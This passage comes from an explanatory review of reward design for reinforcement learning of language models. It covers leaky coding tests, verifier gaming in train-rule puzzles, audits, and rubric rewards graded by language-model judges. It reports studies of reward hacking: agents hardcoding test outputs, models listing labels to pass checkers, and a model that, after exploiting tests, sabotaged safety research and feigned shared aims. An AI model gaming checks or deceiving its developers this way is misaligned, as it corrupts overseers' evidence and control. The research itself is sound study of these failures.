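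The width of the ranges also affected the scores. With easy-to-verify training problems, raising α and β from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the scores to 59.4 and 68.6. With the mixed problems, 0.1 was best. The researchers chose the best range for each kind of problem using the same tests they used for HERO's main results, so those results may be slightly too high. Even the worst range they tried did better than the checker alone.

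Increasing the reward model from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters added little. The easy score rose from 62.0 to 62.8 and the hard score fell from 73.2 to 71.4. The larger model may be no better at its task in HERO, which is to rank responses with the same verdict. The researchers found that, in the median group, the smaller model scored a pass above a failure 92 per cent of the time. But in HERO the checker separates passes from failures, and the researchers didn't measure how well either reward model ranks failures against one another.

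### Beyond mathematics

All of this evidence comes from mathematics and models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A language model grades the hard tests, and each problem gets only one answer, so a score on the 250 problems has a standard error of about three points. HERO also has no defence against a checker's false positives, since a wrong answer that passes earns a reward of at least 0.95.

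Tao and colleagues suggest that tests of code, safety constraints or format constraints could replace the maths checker, but did not try this. Their narrow reward ranges suit maths because a response that passes usually has the right answer. Passing a format check guarantees much less. For the earlier request for three bullet points on removing a wine stain, HERO would give 1.05 to a reply with useful bullets, 0.95 to one with empty bullets and −0.05 to a useful paragraph. The average of the three is 0.65, so training would encourage the empty bullets almost as strongly as the useful ones, whereas the penalty Pyatkin and colleagues used discouraged the empty ones.

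A wider range for passes would correct this. With β at 0.9, the useful bullets would earn 1.9 and the empty ones 0.1, which is below the average but still more than the paragraph would earn. The reward model would then have far more influence than in any of the maths experiments, where the widest range was 0.2.

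## Coding tests and puzzles: exact checkers that accept wrong answers

Unlike most maths checkers, tests for code and puzzles often accept wrong answers. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the checker runs it on 2 and 5, then on 1 and 9. A program that always returns the second number passes both tests, although it gives the wrong result for 7 and 3. The checker is *exact*, because its result on those two tests is certain and never varies, but it isn't *complete*, because a program can pass them without doing the task.

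Test suites in common use accept some wrong solutions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time, so the error doesn't average out during training.

Tests that reject correct programs can also lead to wrong programs being accepted. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them see and edit most of the tests. On nine problems, the tests rejected some valid solutions or broke the problem's own rules. The agents wrote the expected outputs for particular tests into their programs in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the others. For some of the nine, cheating was practically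 the only way to pass.

### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to infer the rule behind the labels. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Because many rules can be correct, the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether every label comes out right, rather than comparing the rule with a reference answer.

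Some models instead answered with a list, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound". A list reproduces every label, so it passes, but it contains no rule and can't classify a new train. Other answers looked like rules but only named individual cars, as in "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 3_1".

To expose these answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars, left their colours and other properties unchanged, and checked the same answers again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of the old names fails. In the table, a shortcut is an answer that passes the original check but fails after the renaming. Genuine solutions and shortcuts add up to the original pass rate.

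| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250: original check | Hardest 250: after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 77% | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 5% | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

On the hardest puzzles, the original checker would have ranked GPT-5 nano well above GPT-5, even though nano found a real rule only 3 per cent of the time.

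Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the eight models they classed as trained without it produced any. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because their classification of OpenAI's models is a presumption and two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts. Three of the eight models classed as trained without RLVR were also Ministral models, whose answers were syntactically valid only 47 to 61 per cent of the time, so they had fewer chances to pass, with or without a shortcut.

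A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the check on renamed puzzles. With the original checker, the scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

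This repair needed only a better program, not a learned scorer. But the new check is incomplete too, because a model could describe each eastbound train by its own combination of colours and lengths. That description would still pass after the renaming without being a general rule. Testing the answer on trains the model had not seen would catch many such cases.

### Effects beyond the coding tasks

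In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined what else a model learns when it exploits coding tests. They told a pretrained model about ways to pass tests without solving the problem, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production.

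The model learned to exploit the tests. It also behaved worse on unrelated evaluations, in ways that no checker had rewarded. It sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims.

The researchers found three remedies. The first was to prevent the exploits, for example by having a learned scorer penalise them, which works only as long as the scorer detects them. The second was safety training with human preferences. With ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, whereas more varied prompts were effective. The third, called *inoculation prompting*, was to change the training instructions to describe exploiting the tests as acceptable. The model still exploited the tests, but the behaviour no longer spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports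 that this was the most reliable remedy. This result suggests that the behaviour had spread partly because the model had learned to do something it had been told was wrong.

Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models learned to exploit the tests, but wider misbehaviour appeared inconsistently. In the four runs where Olmo models had learned the exploits from documents, the average rate of misaligned behaviour ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. Much of that came from one scenario, in which the model could frame a colleague for misconduct.

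Jose and Stastny found a clearer spread of misalignment in Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Changing the instructions reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to exploit the tests, a benefit the UK team did not find. Teaching the model the same attitude beforehand, through about 56,000 invented documents, led it to speak favourably of reward hacking when asked, but it ended up more misaligned than a model without the documents.

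These studies matter for dividing a standard because a checker that accepts wrong answers may harm behaviour beyond the norm it scores. A developer might score programming tasks with automated tests and honesty with a learned reward model, and still find that a gap in the tests has made the model less honest.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, model mathematically how accepted errors grow. They divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the checker stays fixed and passes every correct response. If the policy produces the three groups with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N, the average reward is the probability of passing, p = p_G + p_H. The share of passing responses that are accepted errors is q = p_H / p.

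The chance of a correct response is p(1 − q). Writing a dot for the rate of change during training,

$$\dot{p}_G = (1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q}$$

The first term is the gain in correctness from passing more often. The second is the loss as the passing responses shift towards errors. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever the loss is larger:

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

For this analysis, training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in continuous time, so the reward itself can never fall. The balance between accepted errors and correct responses then changes at the rate

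$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N) + q\,\|\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\|^2\Big]$$

where s̄ for each group is the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters raises that log-probability fastest.

The first term in the brackets is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. When it is negative, it counteracts the growth of accepted errors. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. It grows with q because accepted errors contribute more of the reward as they become more common, so their growth can reinforce itself.

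The simplest example has one prompt, one response of each kind, and a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Leakage is then always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the share of accepted errors grows whenever they are more common than correct responses. The table gives the rates of change, per unit of training time, from three starting points.

| Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Change in reward | Change in correct | Change in accepted errors |
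|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.0686 | +0.0182 | +0.0504 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.0126 | −0.0018 | +0.0144 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.0126 | +0.0144 | −0.0018 |

When the policy starts with many rejected responses, correct responses and errors that pass the checker both gain probability as the rejected ones lose it. Errors gain faster, but correctness still improves. When only a tenth of the responses are rejected and errors outnumber correct responses by two to one, leakage and bias add up to −1 + 1.33 = 0.33. Errors then take some of their probability from correct responses, so reward rises while correctness falls. If correct responses outnumber errors, the correct responses gain instead.

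A language model's responses share parameters, so leakage can take other values, and wrong answers that the checker accepts can become more common even when they start as a minority of passing responses. In one of the paper's simulations, they started at 30 per cent. Correctness improved for a while and then declined, while the reward rose throughout.

### What the training record leaves out

The last two rows of the table show the same change in reward. They describe the same training process, except that the correct response and the accepted error are swapped. The checker passes both responses in either case, so the policy receives the same rewards and makes the same updates. Everything the developer could log, including the responses, verdicts, parameters and gradients, would be identical.

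Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this. A monitor that uses only the training record can't detect whether accepted errors exist, because it would raise an alarm just as often if there were none. Even if errors are known to exist, the monitor isn't guaranteed to identify which passing responses are wrong. And no adjustment to training based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, because an update that does so under one labelling of passing responses as right or wrong does the opposite when the labels are swapped. A penalty for drifting from a reference model has the same limitation, because it restricts how far the policy moves without any information about which direction is right.

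These limits concern what a monitor can guarantee when its only information about the task is the checker's verdicts. A person who knows that the puzzle required a rule can see at once that "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" is a wrong answer. That knowledge comes from outside the training record, and more data from the same checker can't replace it.

### Audits

An *audit* supplies this knowledge by determining whether a passing response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to correct each update. They estimate the direction that makes accepted errors more likely, remove the part that would affect the reward's growth, and move the policy in the opposite direction to what remains. The reward is the sum of correct responses and accepted errors, so a correction that reduces accepted errors without changing the reward's growth increases correct responses by the same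 amount. The guarantee holds only if the correction is stronger than the pressure from the checker and the audits cover the errors that the policy produces.

They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table, giving a 12-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong somewhere before them, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. The table shows the results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

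| Training | Passed the checker | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all passing responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited at random | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the passing responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. A simpler correction, without the step that protects the reward's growth, ended with similar accuracy but improved more slowly at first.

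The experiment confirms the mechanism in a setting designed to produce it. The model had already learned to copy the hint, one trick worked on every prompt, and the audits were free and never wrong. The first condition also occurred in *Countdown-Code*, which its 2026 paper describes as a controlled environment where models can edit both a program and its tests. There, reinforcement learning amplified hacks that models had picked up in earlier fine-tuning. The assumption of no false negatives is harder to defend, because some maths checkers reject many correct answers. If training makes the model produce fewer of these rejected correct answers, overall correctness can fall even while accepted errors decline.

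A norm checked by code still needs a second source of information about correctness. The checker for the online shop's language rule counts Greek letters, but somebody still has to read some of the replies that pass. If 20 randomly chosen replies contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 300 clean replies, the limit is about 1 per cent. The shop would also need new samples as training continues, because the policy may start making new errors after the first sample is taken.

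### Ordinary bugs in ordinary tests

Wrong programs that a checker accepts don't always become more common during training. Zhang trained three small coding models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 short Python tasks. One version of each model was rewarded using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about 105 per task. For the main model, the version trained on the larger set scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on held-out tasks, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set didn't grow over 400 training steps in any of the three models.

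For the main model, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests and confirmed that 48 per cent were wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or inputs that the task didn't allow. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so training seems to have left existing bugs uncorrected rather than taught new ones.

The result probably differs from those for the train puzzles and the copied hint because those tricks carry over to more tasks. Listing labels works on every train puzzle, so every puzzle reinforces it, whereas exploiting a missed edge case in one Python task brings no reward on the next. The models were also small and the training short, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models, which are better at finding a trick that works on every task.

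Zhang's study also shows that developers can look for weak points in the tests before training. For each task, the untrained model wrote 16 programs, and code calculated what proportion of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. Tasks with a high proportion were largely the ones where the tests later accepted wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). During training, 46 per cent of rewarded programs on the flagged tasks failed the larger set, compared with 2 per cent on the rest. As a related precaution, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes running many generated answers through the checker to see which wrong ones it accepts.

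### A learned scorer as the second source

People can't read every passing response, and a second program is useful only if someone can think of the right test. A learned scorer can take both the task and the answer as input, which gives it information the checker lacks. *SWE-RM* (2025) used such a scorer in reinforcement learning for software-engineering agents because test suites are noisy and give sparse feedback.

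The evidence for language-model judges is most favourable when the error is plain to a reader. In *EvilGenie*, the judges read each problem and the agent's final program. On problems with sound tests, two judges made no mistakes, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. Adding tests that the agents hadn't seen improved detection only slightly, and three of Claude's solutions passed those tests with methods that didn't solve the problem in general. But the data contained only 12 cases of cheating or similar misbehaviour. People also reviewed mainly the programs that some automatic method had flagged, so they could have missed errors that every method overlooked. The judges did worse on the nine problems with faulty tests, where people could also reasonably disagree.

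Language-model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, so they need to be checked against human labels. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its two language-model judges agreed with each other on 93.6 per cent of runs, but when people labelled 25 usable cases, each judge matched the human labels on only 19 (76 per cent). The researchers treat these cases as a targeted audit of disagreements, so this figure doesn't estimate the judges' overall accuracy. In the cases where the judges agreed with each other, they still contradicted the human labels about a fifth of the time.

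A learned scorer is less useful when it has to solve the task to recognise the error. In an exploratory test, Zhang found that two frontier models were only weakly able to recognise their own wrong programs that had passed the tests.

Putting the learned scorer's verdict into the reward adds a risk, because the policy then trains against the scorer as well as the checker. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a scorer's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training, and that independent errors and robustness to the policy's adaptation mattered more.

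A more cautious approach is to keep the learned scorer out of the reward and use it to choose which passing responses people audit. Auditors would then see suspicious cases, but they would never see a response that the scorer always rates as harmless. The random audits in Moya and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because every passing response had some chance of selection. Developers who use a learned scorer this way should therefore also have people audit a random sample of the responses it doesn't flag.

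## Rubrics graded by language models

For many requests, no test suite or reference answer can determine whether a reply is good. In these cases, developers can use a rubric alone and have a language model do all the grading.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. OpenAI's propositions about refusals applied to a whole type of reply, whereas each of these rubrics belongs to a single prompt. If c_j is 1 when the judge says the reply meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight, the reward is a weighted average, as in the checklist method:

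$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With one criterion, and a program that compares the answer with a reference in place of the judge, this is the ordinary RLVR reward.

One rubric grades answers about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the whole deficit quickly can cause harm. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. The full-dose answer calculates 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it. The cautious answer recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no working.

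| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, strict judge | Full dose, lenient judge | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood readings | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
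| Mentions the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | No | Yes |
| Says the deficit is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The strict judge ranks the cautious answer first. The lenient judge also passes two criteria that the dangerous full-dose answer only half meets, so it ranks that answer first.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which generally worked better than the weighted sum. A policy trained on these ratings scored 35.9 per cent on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. A policy trained on ratings given without a rubric scored 23.9 per cent. HealthBench also uses a language model to grade answers against rubrics, so a policy that had merely learned to satisfy such graders would do well on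 it too. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is harder to explain that way, but it was smaller.

### Credits that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), including Gunjal and two co-authors from *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how far a policy can exploit the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini, the judge from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model. Before training, they compared both judges with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 per cent in both domains. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors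 were false positives.

The three frontier models then served as a reference panel, which graded the policy during training but did not affect its reward. Every 25 steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik} J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik}}$$

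N is 1 if criterion k on prompt i is newly credited, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. If the panel unanimously rejects 8 of 20 equally weighted new credits, the exploitation rate is 40 per cent. A credit that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploitation, which keeps the estimate conservative.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
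| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel found that about two-thirds of what the policy had started getting credit for was missing from its replies. The rise in medicine was nearly the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The rate can also rise for a duller reason. A judge that wavers over borderline replies will keep producing some new credits by chance, and these make up a larger share of the total once real improvement slows. The HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge (GPT-4.1), are better evidence that the policy got worse:

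| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the training reward kept rising. Each combination of judge and domain had only one run, so chance may account for some of the difference.

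The panel is not always right either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain, using a score that gives passes and failures equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both domains, about the same as the panel members, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credits in GPT-OSS-120B's runs.

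Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write ten answers to each question, and measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

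where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four runs it closely followed the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But because the gap measures progress towards the rubric, it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

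### Three types of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 rejected credits. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions. The examples in the table apply the three types to the bicarbonate rubric.

| Error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | The reply shows the calculation but not the lower dose | 36.0% |
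| Treating implied content as stated | The reply recommends 150 mEq, and the judge infers the reason | 34.6% |
| Matching too loosely | The reply mentions side effects, but not those of overcorrection | 29.4% |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

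Incomplete lists account for only about 3 per cent of all the errors, though they look like the easiest for code to catch. If a criterion requires three symptoms, a model can extract them and a program can count them, much as RLR3 divides the work, but the model still has to decide what counts as a symptom.

Code could help more with criteria that join two requirements. In 32.9 per cent of the errors, the judge enforced only one of the two, although its instructions said to fail a criterion if any part was missing. A developer could split each of these criteria into separate questions and have code give credit only if every answer is yes. This would prevent the judge from skipping a requirement, though it could still answer a question incorrectly.

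For implied content, a developer could require the judge to quote the sentence that meets the criterion and use code to check that it appears in the reply. That would catch invented evidence, but not an irrelevant quotation. For loose matches, code can help only when a criterion names something exact, such as 150 mEq. Even then, finding "150" in a reply doesn't show that the reply recommends that dose. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test any of these fixes.

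### Omissions from the rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse reply if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The judges without rubrics also gave scores from 1 to 7:

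| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the mix of criteria in the rubrics. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight was for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of "contains" criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of "avoids" criteria met fell slightly. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer replies contained more claims and therefore more false ones, but meeting more "contains" criteria had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false.

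These are correlations, and the judges without rubrics were not neutral, because their instructions were themselves a short rubric, with scores for conciseness and relevance and a warning that a long list with several errors should lose to a shorter accurate answer. A different standard might give a different result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how to combine rubric verdicts, made a similar comparison with two other judges. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66 per cent of decided pairs and the other in 94 per cent. In science, one preferred it in 1 per cent of pairs and the other in 90 per cent. In writing, both preferred the trained policy almost every time.

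A developer can find errors by the judge by keeping the rubric and changing the judge, and find omissions from the rubric by keeping the judge and removing the rubric. A stronger judge reduced the damage in both tests. Without rubrics, the overall score in medicine fell by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. The score still fell with the stronger judge because a judge can't enforce a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

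Criteria about what to avoid are hard to write because nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suspected that language models are poor at anticipating the failures that matter.

### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) appeared to contradict these results. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with expert rubrics. They tested 12 training judges and scored the resulting policies with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The table shows some results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on the harder HealthBench questions. Agreement is the training judge's F1 score against the three reference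 models.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21 |

A judge's agreement with the reference models at best roughly predicted the quality of the policy trained with it. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference models equally often, but training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen made the policy worse than before. The cause of that decline is unknown. Averaged over all tasks, Gemma 4 26B came within one point of the best judge available, at about 1 per cent of the cost of grading with the reference models. An even cheaper rule for choosing a judge, which usually chose GPT-OSS-20B, fell 2.7 points short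 on average. On the full HealthBench test, it fell 6.2 points short and captured less than half of the possible improvement.

These results do not show that a cheap judge matches the best ones, because nobody trained a policy with any of the three reference models as the judge. Plesner and colleagues also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results. They report that very weak judges can do harm. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy ended up writing replies about one token long.

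The two studies differ in ways that remove much of the conflict:

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Medicine, science | Medicine, law, finance |
| Rubrics | Generated by language models, no negative weights | Written by experts, some negative weights |
| Policies | Qwen2.5, 7 to 32 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion |
| Training judges | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-120B | 12, including GPT-OSS-120B |
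| Length of training | About 475 steps in medicine | About 100 steps, or 50 for law and finance |
| Scoring without a rubric | Yes | No |

The inexpensive judges that Plesner and colleagues tested were not all weak by the standard of Mahmoud and colleagues, who used one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, as their strong judge. GPT-OSS-120B graded a sample of replies for 8 cents, compared with $1.43 for Claude Opus 4.6. Plesner and colleagues did not train with GPT-4o-mini.

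The length of training probably matters most. The HealthBench runs in the cheap-judge study ended at step 100. At that step, Mahmoud and colleagues' policies differed by only about one point, and the policy with the weaker judge was still improving. It did not begin to decline until after step 200. If they had stopped at step 100, they could reasonably have concluded that the weaker judge was good enough.

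The newer results don't count against the finding about omissions either, because the reference models graded every policy with the rubric. In the legal and financial runs, replies grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, close to the maximum allowed. Plesner and colleagues say they can't tell whether the added text is useful detail or padding.

Disagreement remains over whether a judge's agreement with stronger models, measured before training, predicts how well it will work. Gemma 4 26B gave the same verdict as the reference models on 79 per cent of hard HealthBench criteria, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 83 per cent on the medical criteria in the other study. The two studies used different replies and rubrics, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Training a policy for 450 steps with Gemma as the judge would show whether its performance also peaks and then declines.

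### Rubric dropout

Two other studies kept the rubrics and changed how they affect the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that a fixed rubric makes an easy target. If a bulleted summary always earns credit for "well organised", the policy can learn to open every answer with one. They therefore removed a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. With m_j equal to 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward becomes

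$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

The method scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge grades every criterion anyway, so the method adds no judge calls.

Dropout makes the reward vary more for a rollout whose lead depends on a single criterion than for one whose lead is spread over many. Suppose one rollout leads its group by 1 point on one criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. If each criterion has an independent 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first rollout and only 0.16 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

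The experiments used HealthBench's harder questions and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them to track quality. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Peak without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
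| Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50 per cent dropout and 21.5 points without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a better model than the full run with dropout. But finding the peak requires a better judge than the one that supplies the reward, or a signal like the self-internalization gap.

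Dropping criteria helped smaller models less consistently. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, dropping 30 per cent of the criteria raised the medical score by 1.7 points, but dropping 50 per cent did not improve it. The largest model did slightly worse in medicine with 60 per cent of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer. Each setting was run once.

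Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together, which Yang and colleagues call *block dropout*, removes the requirement half the time. Block dropout scored better than independent dropout in both domains and at all three model sizes. Neither version can penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

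### Protocol-level rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, a reply that misses the crucial decision can make up the lost points with easy additions. The researchers tested this by editing the model's medical answers before any training. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, whereas deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

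Their method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. Let q_i be 1 if the reply satisfies criterion i. For a fault to avoid, q_i is 1 if the fault is absent. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

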